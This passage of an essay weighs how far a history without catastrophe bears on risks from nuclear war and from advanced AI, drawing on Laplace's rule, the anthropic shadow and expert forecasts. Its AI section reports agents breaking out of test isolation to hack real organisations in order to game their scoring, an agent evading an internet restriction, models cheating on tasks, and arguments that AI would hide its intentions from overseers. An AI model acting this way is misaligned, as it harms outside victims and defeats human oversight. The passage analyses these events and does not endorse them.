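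The slowdown is better evidence, because it concerns what is happening now. It counts against expecting dramatic change simply because growth has been exponential. It has little bearing on whether a particular invention is dangerous, since a laboratory could make a mirror bacterium even in a stagnant economy.

Both men agree that specific evidence can outweigh starting probabilities like these. Alexander puts the chance of being born in Los Angeles at 0.05 percent, but a person who sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward window should immediately disregard that number.

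### Goodman's emeralds

It is hard to say what would count as seeing the sign, because anyone can find some respect in which the present is new. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how easy this is in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if somebody examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit the record equally well but imply different colors for emeralds first examined after that date, so we can't tell from the record which one to extend.

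A doomsayer could use the same trick by defining a word that covers every harmless technology up to this year and every ruinous one after it. That would fool nobody, but some real claims to novelty are hardly better. A product may be the first to reach a billion users in a month, but that matters here only if reaching them quickly is part of how the harm would happen. A skeptic can just as easily describe novelty away, since a spade and a hydrogen bomb can both be called "just another tool."

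Goodman's answer was to prefer words that people have long used in successful predictions, such as "green" rather than "grue". This rule would have failed in 1945. "Bomb" was a well-established word, and no bomb had ever destroyed a city, so following the rule would have meant predicting that no bomb would. Physicists knew that splitting nuclei releases millions of times more energy, weight for weight, than any chemical explosive, so they could identify what was new about the atomic bomb and calculate what difference it would make.

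Baldwin had good grounds for claiming that aircraft were something new, because they had changed how war would reach civilians. But the one calculation he described to the Commons was about how much sky the defenders would have to search. That helped to show that the bombers would arrive, but he had no similar calculation of how much of a city they could destroy or how soon its people would rebuild it.

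## How the reply weakens once the technology exists

The first-cause reply explains why the catastrophe didn't happen in the centuries before nuclear weapons, but people have now lived with those weapons for 81 years, and it could have happened during that time.

Since 1945, no two nuclear-armed states have used nuclear weapons on each other. Some have still fought each other, as India and Pakistan did in Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested bombs.

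### When to start the clock

The count of years without a nuclear catastrophe could start in 1945, when the United States built the first bombs. But it dropped two of them on Japan that August, so a skeptic who starts there has to explain why those bombings don't count as the catastrophe. The natural explanation is that only one side had the bomb, which makes the bombings a different kind of event from a war between two nuclear powers. In that case, the count should start in 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb. If the feared event is a war that could destroy civilization, the count should start later still, perhaps around 1960, when arsenals were large.

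| Clock starts | Quiet years to 2026 | Upper bound per year (rule of three) | Chance in the next century (Laplace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 81 | 3.7% | 55% |
| 1949 | 77 | 3.9% | 56% |
| 1960 | 66 | 4.5% | 60% |

The starting date has little effect on the numbers, though it matters a good deal to what they measure. The choice of prior affects the numbers more. With the record starting in 1949, replacing Laplace's prior with Jeffreys's lowers the chance of a nuclear war in the next century from 56 percent to about 34 percent. Neither figure reflects any knowledge of missiles, treaties or governments.

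### What the quiet years rule out

If the yearly chance of nuclear war since 1949 had been 10 percent, the chance of avoiding one for all 77 years would have been about 1 in 3,300. At 5 percent a year, it would have been 2 percent. Anyone who thought in 1949 that the danger was that high and would stay there was probably wrong.

Lower annual risks fit the record easily. If the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years is 46 percent, but the chance of one within a century is 63 percent. If the risk is 0.1 percent a year, those chances are 93 percent and less than 10 percent. The 77-year record is only about twice as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one.

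Years may also be the wrong unit, because a nuclear war would probably grow out of a crisis or an ordinary war, and very large wars were rare even before the bomb. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) puts the average wait between conflicts with at least 10 million casualties at 136 years. If such conflicts occur at a constant rate and nuclear weapons made no difference, the chance of going 81 years without one is about 55 percent. Similarly, most of the simulated histories in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) contain a peace at least as long as the one after 1940, and its model gives a 43 percent chance per century of a war as deadly as the Second World War.

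Nuclear deterrence may explain the long peace, as the skeptic would like to believe, but the peace is too short to prove it. If it was just a lull between great wars, nuclear weapons have had few serious opportunities to be used, and the 77 years are a weaker test than they appear.

### False alarms

On 5 October 1960 the early-warning system of NORAD, the North American air defence command, indicated with 99.9 percent certainty that the United States was under nuclear attack. The cause was a signal from a radar in Greenland that had reflected off the Moon. On 9 November 1979 an operator mistakenly connected a tape of a simulated attack to NORAD's system. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) describes both incidents and counts 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack between 1977 and 1984.

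In the best-known case, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles in September 1983, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm. Tegmark's essay *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) suggests that without Petrov, and without the naval officer Vasilii Arkhipov during the Cuban missile crisis, there might already have been a global nuclear war. The essay adds that a computer in Petrov's place would have followed the protocol.

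Doomsayers take such incidents as proof that humanity has been lucky. Skeptics answer that the safeguards worked, since somebody caught the mistake every time. Both are partly right, because the yearly risk of war is the number of alarms in a year multiplied by the chance that any one of them leads to war. Each new incident raises the estimate of how often alarms occur, but its harmless ending lowers the estimate of how likely an alarm is to start a war.

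The 1,152 alarms don't strengthen the skeptic's case beyond what eight years without war already show. By the rule of three, the chance that any one alarm would start a war was probably below 0.26 percent. At about 144 alarms a year, that still allows a yearly risk of roughly 30 percent, which is the same bound the eight years give without counting alarms.

Counting only serious incidents doesn't help the doomsayer's case much either. If there have been ten since 1949, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1-in-12 chance of ending in nuclear war. Ten incidents in 77 years is 0.13 a year, so the yearly risk is about 1.1 percent, slightly less than the 1.3 percent Laplace's rule gives when applied to the 77 years without nuclear war.

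Asking what stopped each incident is more informative. In 1979 a routine check worked. Officers compared the warning with data directly from the radars and satellites, which showed no missiles. In 1983 the outcome depended more on the judgment of one man, Petrov, which is better evidence for the doomsayer. But Petrov didn't control any missiles, and his superiors might have caught the mistake themselves. Nobody can say how likely that was, and much of the dispute over near misses depends on guesses like this.

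### Estimates of the yearly risk

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. Less worried respondents often cited the long success of deterrence, which is partly the record argument applied to the period since 1945.

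Their answers also bear on the dispute about accidents. The median respondent would not have changed their forecast after an accidental nuclear explosion. Yet the median expert thought the risk would fall by 20 percent if every nuclear state reviewed its safeguards against accidental or inadvertent use, so that expert must attribute at least a fifth of the risk to accidents and misunderstandings.

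In 2022, professional forecasters gave a 0.35 percent chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin that year, according to Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*. They thought this was similar to the yearly risk during the Cold War. The physicist David Gross recently gave what he called a crude estimate of 2 percent a year, according to Particle.news' *Nobel Physicist David Gross Puts Nuclear-War Risk at 2% a Year*. At that rate, the chance of war would pass one half after about 35 years, which is the time frame Gross gave, and the average wait would be 50 years.

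| Source of estimate | Event | Yearly probability | Chance of 77 quiet years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 security experts, 2005 | Nuclear attack | 2.2% | 18% |
| David Gross | Nuclear war | 2% | 21% |
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat | 0.68% | 59% |
| Metaculus forecasters, 2022 | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.35% | 76% |
| 110 experts, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million | 0.24% | 83% |
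| 41 superforecasters, 2024 | Nuclear weapons kill 10 million | 0.05% | 96% |

Some of the spread arises because the estimates are for different events. A single bomb on a military base would count as use in combat but would not kill 10 million people. Even so, the highest estimate is more than forty times the lowest, and the record since 1949 is only about five times as likely under the lowest estimate as under the highest. People who make these estimates therefore have to rely mainly on what they believe about governments and weapons.

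### Nuclear war and human extinction

A nuclear war might not end civilization, let alone humanity. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) separates a conventional war turning nuclear from a limited nuclear war becoming all-out. For humanity to go extinct, an all-out war would also have to kill the people in countries that weren't bombed.

Scouras (2019) says in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* that people who call nuclear war an existential risk do so carelessly. Most forecasters also treat extinction as much less likely than mass death. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert gave an 8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, but only a 0.55 percent chance that they would cause extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 4 percent and 0.074 percent. Dividing each extinction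 figure by the matching mass-death figure suggests, very roughly, that a war on that scale would have a 7 percent chance of killing everyone on the experts' figures and a 2 percent chance on the superforecasters'.

Nuclear winter is the main way so many people could die. Soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out, and could dim sunlight for years and ruin harvests worldwide. Scouras warns that nuclear winter could kill more people than the weapons' better-understood effects, but says its consequences are highly uncertain.

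Researchers disagree mostly about how much would burn and how much of the soot would rise high enough to cool the climate. In 2022 a team led by Lili Xia at Rutgers University estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. A Los Alamos group had found in 2018 that fires from a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, would have little effect on the climate. Critics objected that the area the group simulated held too little fuel to represent a dense city. A 2025 review by the US National Academies found large uncertainties at every stage, from the fires to the effects on food. Even under Xia's estimate, billions would survive, so a severe nuclear winter is not enough to support a doomsayer's prediction of extinction.

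The first-cause reply is still strong here, because the years since 1949 have passed without a large nuclear war and so don't show what one would do to the climate. Governments have exploded hundreds of nuclear bombs in the open air without causing a nuclear winter, but they did so over deserts and oceans, where there were no cities to burn. The raids on German and Japanese cities in the Second World War are a closer precedent, but those fires were spread over several years.

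### The anthropic shadow

Some doomsayers would discount even the years since 1949, because people can only look back on a history that somebody survived. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* applies this reasoning to the close calls. It compares our survival to the apparent fine-tuning of the universe for life, which some people take as evidence of God. It argues that if the existence of many other universes would weaken that inference, the existence of many other worlds would also weaken the inference from our survival to a low risk of nuclear catastrophe.

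Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom made the general argument earlier, in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), mostly about natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. They point out that we could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck in the last million years, because nobody would be here to look for it. Disasters of that size and date are in the "shadow", so they are missing from a count of past disasters.

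Their simplest model has two quantities. P is the chance that a catastrophe occurred in some past period, and Q is the chance that humanity would survive it. For people who know that humanity did survive, the probability that the catastrophe occurred is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is one half and Q is one tenth, this comes to 1/11, and P is 5.5 times as large. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that survivors would underestimate the danger by that factor. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so they hold that history gives no basis for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

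### Survival as evidence

Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts the arithmetic in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) but argues that it leaves out part of the evidence. Survivors do tend to see fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel.

In an example with the same numbers, the geological record covers 22 periods and contains two supervolcanic eruptions, and humanity has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving each eruption. Geologists want to know whether the true chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 11, which matches the record, or 1 in 2.

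Among worlds that survive all 22 periods, those where the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 will typically have had about two eruptions, and those where it is 1 in 11 will usually have had none. Among survivors, two eruptions therefore favour the higher chance by about 15 to 1, which is the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues. But a world with the higher chance has only about a 2 in a million chance of surviving all 22 periods, compared with 15 percent for a world with the lower chance, so survival favours the lower chance by about 79,000 to 1. Together, these favour 1 in 11 by about 5,000 to 1, exactly as the evidence would if the eruptions had been harmless.

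Thomas also imagines a Martian called Jill who studies the Earth from a safe distance. She could have watched humanity die out, so its survival is ordinary evidence for her. Jack, on Earth, knows everything she knows about eruptions and survival. The only difference between them is who they are, and Thomas can't see how either of them could learn anything about volcanoes from that.

If Thomas is right, some well-known precautions were unnecessary. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues corrected their bound on the natural extinction rate by taking for granted that humans had survived long enough to do science. Thomas replies that this survival is evidence of a low extinction rate, and that the correction disappears once it is counted. He makes a similar case against the method used in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* to avoid the bias. An earlier post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also concluded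 that simply counting past disasters is probably sound, though its author saw a high chance of having missed something, since many smart people disagreed.

### The Cold War as a test case

*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* gives a nuclear example in which the Cold War had either a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, and the two were equally likely beforehand. People who find themselves alive afterwards should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1, because the chance of survival was 90 percent under the lower risk and 1 percent under the higher.

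The two standard rules for reasoning about one's own existence both give this answer. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people reason as if they were chosen at random from everyone who exists. The self-indication assumption (SIA) also gives extra weight, in advance, to possible worlds with more people. The rules disagree about some other puzzles, but they agree here because every world that fits the evidence has the same population.

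The example assumes only one inhabited planet. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* relies on many worlds, but the argument fails there too. Suppose every planet has a billion people before its Cold War and, if it survives, another billion after. If the danger is high everywhere, only about 1 person in 101 lives after a Cold War. If it is low, about 9 in 19 do. Under SSA, finding yourself in the later group still favours the low risk by about 48 to 1. It would be neutral only if you excluded everyone who lived before a Cold War from the comparison.

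In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose that a person should multiply the chance that somebody with exactly her memories exists by the chance of being that person among all the observers there are. They argue that the choice of comparison group doesn't affect the substantive conclusions as long as the group is large enough for the question. A question about who survives a Cold War therefore needs a group that includes people from before it.

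The question is still unsettled. Thomas expects some philosophers to reject his view of how people should apply known chances when those chances also affect how many observers exist. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) treats the existence of life as evidence, but acknowledges that its argument depends on rejecting the view that we should take our existence for granted from the start. Anyone who consistently holds that view will learn less from having survived.

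### Wars that most people would survive

Even if Thomas is wrong, the anthropic shadow hides little of the nuclear record. In the model of Ćirković and colleagues, Q, the chance that humanity survives the catastrophe, is probably close to 1 for nuclear war. The tournament experts' figures imply a Q of about 0.93 for a war that kills at least a tenth of humanity. With P at one half, survivors would underestimate the danger by a factor of only 1.04, compared with 5.5 for the supervolcano.

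*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* credits Michael Vassar with observing that if nuclear wars were frequent and people usually rebuilt after them, we should expect to find traces of one in our past. We find none, and survivorship can't explain why, because a war that killed nine people in ten would still leave hundreds of millions to remember it.

Survivorship and the first-cause reply are different reasons to discount a past without catastrophe, as Jill's case shows. If she had watched the Earth from the safety of Mars throughout the nineteenth century, the absence of nuclear war would still have taught her nothing about nuclear weapons, because there weren't any. From 1949 onwards nuclear war was possible, and after 77 years without one she could reasonably conclude that the yearly risk had probably been below 4 percent. A doomsayer on Earth who rejects that conclusion has to explain why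 living on Earth should change it.

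## AI as the claimed first cause

The doomsayer's claim about AI concerns a machine that nobody has built yet, usually called a superintelligence. It would be better than people at nearly all mental work, including planning and persuasion, and would pursue goals its builders never intended. A system that only matches people at most mental work is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Today's leading systems are language models, which companies train on huge amounts of text and also run as *agents*, programs that work through a task step by step and can use tools such as a web browser.

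### Is AI a new kind of cause?

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the danger to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. They count near-extinction and a permanent loss of autonomy as destruction, and they consider the next few thousand years. They think millions of machines only about as clever as a person might be enough, if they were in charge of much of the economy and its weapons.

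On this view, earlier machines could not make a plan and carry it out against the wishes of the people around them. A single missing ability like this is the best kind of support for the first-cause reply. AI can also copy itself and coordinate, the traits that worried Steinhardt.

Governments and corporations are a limited precedent for AGI. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* treats them as a rough comparison because an organized group can do things that no individual can, and a skeptic might point out that humanity has survived them for thousands of years. But they are made of people, so none of them could kill everyone and carry on.

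The best-known case for continuity is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that its benefits and risks come mainly from people putting it to use, which happens slowly. They had looked at about 50 ways organizations use software to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. A more complex tool, for detecting sepsis, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because mistakes on the road are dangerous.

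The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, and that hospitals buying sepsis software are among the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. It also predicts that AI companies will be the first to use each new model, and will use it to build the next one.

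Both sides have evidence about speed, but slow adoption wouldn't show that AI can't cause a catastrophe. The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* similarly objects that gradual effects don't prove that AI belongs with past technologies. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but wrong to treat that as the main question.

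The record will be more useful if AI spreads slowly, because small accidents should then come before large ones and each year of wider use will add some exposure. If a company could go from a harmless system to a capable one inside its own laboratory within months, there would be almost no record.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, note that some skeptics cite the lack of any past catastrophe on this scale. They answer that history is an unreliable guide to AI, but they also call AI's progress exponential, which is a trend taken from history. A doomsayer can consistently use such trends while arguing that AI would be the first technology able to cause the catastrophe. That argument only rules out taking reassurance from earlier machines that couldn't have caused it.

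### Yudkowsky's answer to Caplan

Caplan had asked people with one favourite nightmare why it was so much more compelling than all the others. Yudkowsky answered in *So Far* that he had a causal explanation in the case of AI, and challenged Caplan to say which part of it was false.

He first claimed that intelligence can serve almost any goal, so a clever machine won't automatically be kind. He then argued that a machine with almost any goal has reasons to gather resources, improve itself and hide its intentions from people who might stop it. His example is a machine that makes paperclips. It doesn't hate anyone, but people are made of atoms that it could use. He also thought it more plausible than not that AI could become much more capable very quickly.

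Those claims imply that somebody has to solve the problem of hostile AI. Yudkowsky gave further reasons to think this would be hard. Nobody can repair a space probe on its way to Neptune, so it has to work the first time. The same might be true of a sufficiently powerful AI, which might also search for holes in its builders' safeguards.

Yudkowsky thought a deeper generalization could override the "surface generalization" that technology has turned out well so far. If astronomers saw an asteroid heading for the Earth, he argued, a long history of rising living standards wouldn't make it miss. He also compared the past to a barrel of billiard balls, whose statistics may not hold for a different barrel. The future might be a different barrel because human brains had done all the work so far and soon might not.

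The first-cause reply relies on causal claims to show that the new technology is dangerous. We trust the law of gravity to predict an asteroid's path because it has already predicted the paths of countless others, which gives it an even better record than a surface generalization from past events. Yudkowsky's claims have no such record for machines more capable than people. His first claim, that intelligence can serve any goal, is also only about what is possible, so it doesn't tell us which goals a company's training is likely to produce. He accepted that many people wouldn't find the laws governing AI as clear as the law of gravity.

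Current AI systems give some evidence, but it is mixed. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander writes that language models have turned out surprisingly friendly and seem to know what people value, which earlier theorists had feared no machine could learn. He also writes that many models cheat on the tasks they are given.

### Sixty years without an intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine more intelligent than any person could set off an *intelligence explosion* by designing a better machine, which could design a better one still. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that sixty years of work have not confirmed any step of this scenario. As of November 2025, he found no machine that kept improving itself, none with strategic awareness of its own, and no lethal conflict of goals that engineers couldn't fix.

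El Louadi points out that human researchers thought of every major advance in the design of AI models between 2023 and 2025. The models improved along smooth curves as companies spent more on computing. Progress was also getting more expensive. Yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to about $250 billion over five years, but the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi anticipates the reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and answers that after sixty years, people should become more skeptical of a catastrophe in the near future.

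Most of those sixty years can't support that conclusion. Good described what would happen if a machine surpassed its designers, and none did between 1965 and 2025, just as there was no gas for the matches in the shed to ignite. The long wait suggests that such a machine is hard to build, which is a reason to expect it later, but it isn't evidence about what the machine would do. The exam scores are also weak evidence, because scores can't exceed 100 percent and gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

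El Louadi's evidence from recent models is better. If Yudkowsky's mechanism is real, partly capable machines should show partial signs of it. Some signs have appeared since he wrote. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its own software in May. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

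The results of an independent test were less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. So El Louadi is still right that nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, but he can no longer say that AI contributes little to its own development.

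### Does a harmless release count?

Companies have released many AI models, and none has caused a catastrophe. The harmless release of a model that couldn't have caused one is no evidence about a later model that could. A capable model's record covers only the time since people started using it.

Even then, the record is short. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced public model, on 3 September 2026, and by 7 October it had gone 34 days without a catastrophe. If we assume that the model is capable of causing one, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the risk at about 9 percent a day, which is too high to be reassuring. The public version also refuses advanced requests for help with hacking, so we can infer little from its harmlessness about the same model without those restrictions.

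The hundreds of millions of conversations people have with ChatGPT every day are a good test of ordinary harms such as bad medical advice. A skeptic might also count them as evidence that AI won't cause a catastrophe, but they aren't evidence about a catastrophe that the model couldn't cause.

We can't be certain which models were incapable. Suppose that ten leading models each had an independent 5 percent chance of being capable, and that a capable model has a 20 percent chance of causing the catastrophe if such models are dangerous. The formula used earlier for 100 technologies then gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.9. Someone who initially thought it 50 percent likely that such models are dangerous should lower that to about 47 percent.

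### Crying wolf

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the *New York Times*, said in December 2024 that people were starting to discount warnings about AI "because systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Alexander answered this kind of reasoning with a story, summarized by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). A patient wants to take 100 mg of an experimental drug, and his doctor tells him not to, because nobody knows whether it is safe. He takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning about 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. He decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

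The doctor said only that each dose might kill him, not that a smaller dose would. Alexander thinks a warning that something will happen eventually, and might happen now, isn't proved wrong when it doesn't happen now.

Readers of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that the story assumes some dose is lethal. One asked how many doses the doctor should see the patient survive before deciding the drug is harmless. Another answered that confidence in the danger should fall slowly at first and faster as the expected dates run out, much as confidence that one of your keys will open a door falls as each one fails.

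Alexander's example for AI was a series of warnings about models trained with more and more computing power. Someone might give a 50 percent chance that AI will become capable and dangerous within the next ten tenfold increases in computing power, with each increase equally likely to be the one. If three increases pass harmlessly, that estimate should fall to 41 percent. If the person had instead given a 50 percent chance to the first four increases, the estimate should fall to 20 percent. Both forecasts would have produced three false alarms, but the person should lose more confidence in the second case because that forecast was more definite.

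Definite forecasts that failed are surprisingly hard to find. One reader asked for an example of a falsified prediction about AI danger. Another didn't know where to find one, but complained that warnings about AGI can't be falsified because they come without dates. The usual example is GPT-2, a model that OpenAI held back in 2019, but the company was worried about uses such as fake news and never said that GPT-2 might end the world.

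A doomsayer who said that a particular model *was* capable of causing a catastrophe has to accept its harmless release as evidence of safety, even if the evidence is weak. One who said that it *might* be capable should become slightly less worried. As with Baldwin's bombers, a skeptic who says that today's chatbots couldn't hurt humanity can't also use their good behaviour as evidence about machines that could.

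### Which thresholds have AI models reached?

Some developers now say in advance which abilities would worry them. That makes it harder to move the threshold after each harmless release.

The top level on OpenAI's scale for dangerous abilities is "Critical". For hacking, it roughly means that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach that level.

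The results for biology are less alarming. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) states that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups that want to do harm, but Anthropic judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. No developer appears to have announced a model crossing a threshold for automating AI research.

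Outside evaluators are struggling to measure what the newest AI models can do. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated this length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that it can't reliably measure anything longer with its tasks.

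Meeting one of these thresholds doesn't mean that an AI system could cause human extinction. A model that can break into a power station's computers could do enormous damage, but most people would survive a blackout. Anyone who claims the model could cause extinction would still have to show how it could kill the survivors.

### What the 2026 incidents show

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test would score the agents.

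The attack ended on 13 July. Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. In August OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its controls. In September another OpenAI agent got around a restriction on internet access, and the company paused the training of its most capable models.

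These incidents support part of Yudkowsky's account. The agents took drastic steps for a trivial goal, as he expected a machine that makes paperclips to do. The incidents also show that people can lose track of what their agents are doing. El Louadi's claim that engineers had cut the rate of catastrophic failures by orders of magnitude year after year is now harder to believe. In simulated tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier OpenAI model, according to *The Next Web* (September 2026). The institute had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking, so ordinary users wouldn't see the same rate.

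The incidents don't show that the agents wanted to hurt anyone or could have survived a determined effort to shut them down. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a hacking test, so they had already been told to attack something. How much such incidents should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely they are if advanced AI will be hard to control than if it won't be. If they are three times as likely, someone who saw a 10 percent chance that it will be hard to control should now see a 25 percent chance. The factor of three is a guess, and a skeptic who expects careless testing either way would use a number closer to 1.

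A skeptic like LeCun could add that companies are learning from small failures, as engineers did with jet engines. The pauses in training are some evidence for that, but the September incident shows that the lessons of July and August weren't enough.

Small failures may not come before a large one, because an AI clever enough to overpower people might wait until it could. Alexander defines a warning shot as an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. In his Astral Codex Ten post, he gives a 50 percent chance of one before the "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Suppose that estimate holds for dangerous AI, and safe AI never causes such a scare. Someone who started with a 20 percent chance that AI is dangerous would still have to put the chance at 11 percent if no warning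 shot had come by the point of no return.

### Reference classes for something new

If we can't estimate the probability of catastrophe from the record, we need another source. Freitas-Groff looked for kinds of event that the arrival of superhuman AGI might resemble and calculated how often they ended in extinction. Depending on how he combined them, his estimate of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. These are starting points, which he expects people to adjust. The table gives his results for fifty years.

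| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that meet a new, far more intelligent one | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | 0 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other supposed causes of human extinction | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

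He suggests that AGI belongs most obviously in the class of earlier inventions, which is also the class to which the first-cause reply applies most directly. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so his figures depend on Jeffreys's prior and the number of inventions he counted. The prior gives his lowest figure after about 81 harmless trials and his highest after about seven. If none of those inventions could have caused extinction, there have been no trials, and the same prior gives 50 percent, as it would for any untried invention.

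If AI is classed as a species, there is a precedent for extinction, since people wiped out many of Australia's large mammals. But those animals didn't design people or test them first, and they couldn't switch them off. Skeptics and doomsayers mostly disagree about whether these differences between the animals' situation and ours are enough to save us.

Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side keeps choosing the reference class that suits it. Freitas-Groff thinks the objection is informative but doesn't invalidate the exercise, because the exercise shows which comparison a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. He also finds that AGI is much more likely to take control of resources than to kill everyone. His estimates of the share of human resources it would control range from 5 to 60 percent.

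Cappelen and colleagues instead ask how humanity might survive, and describe four ways. Scientists may fail to build extremely powerful AI, or governments may ban it. If somebody does build it, its goals may not conflict with ours, or people may be able to detect and disable any system whose goals do. In their account, humanity is destroyed only if none of these happens.

If each of the four survival stories has a 50 percent chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is about 6 percent. To lower that to 1 in 1,000, each story's chance of failing would have to be no more than about 18 percent. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk. They also think their approach puts the burden of proof on the skeptic. That seems fair only if there is already some reason to believe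 their two premises, since we consider toasters safe without needing any survival stories.

### Why forecasters disagree

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The tournament ended before ChatGPT came out. The institute's 2026 surveys have focused on when AI will gain various abilities. It thinks recent results show that the median expert has substantially underestimated AI's progress, which makes the old extinction forecasts harder to rely on.

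The institute then studied why people disagree so much. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it had 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half skeptical, discuss the subject for weeks. Neither group moved far towards the other, and by the end the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent.

The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might bring the two groups closer together. The answer to one of the best questions was expected to narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by only about one. The groups were much closer about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, including outcomes short of extinction, and the worried group gave 40 percent. The skeptics thought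 that AI could be harmful but doubted that it could do so much damage so soon.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten attributed the result mostly to selection, arguing that the most skeptical forecasters and the most worried experts could be expected to disagree as much at the end as at the start. This selection is a good reason not to treat 0.12 and 20 percent as the range of informed opinion. In the 2022 tournament, which didn't choose people for their views on AI, the experts' figure was about eight times the superforecasters', whereas in the later study one group's figure was about 170 times the other's. But the institute wanted to study people who disagreed, and selection doesn't explain why weeks of argument changed so few minds.

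Alexander's own estimate is close to the worried group's, though he is estimating something different. He gives a 20 percent chance that the first AIs to pass the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity. He thinks the chance would be 50 percent if companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary business incentives required.

### Are such probabilities any use?

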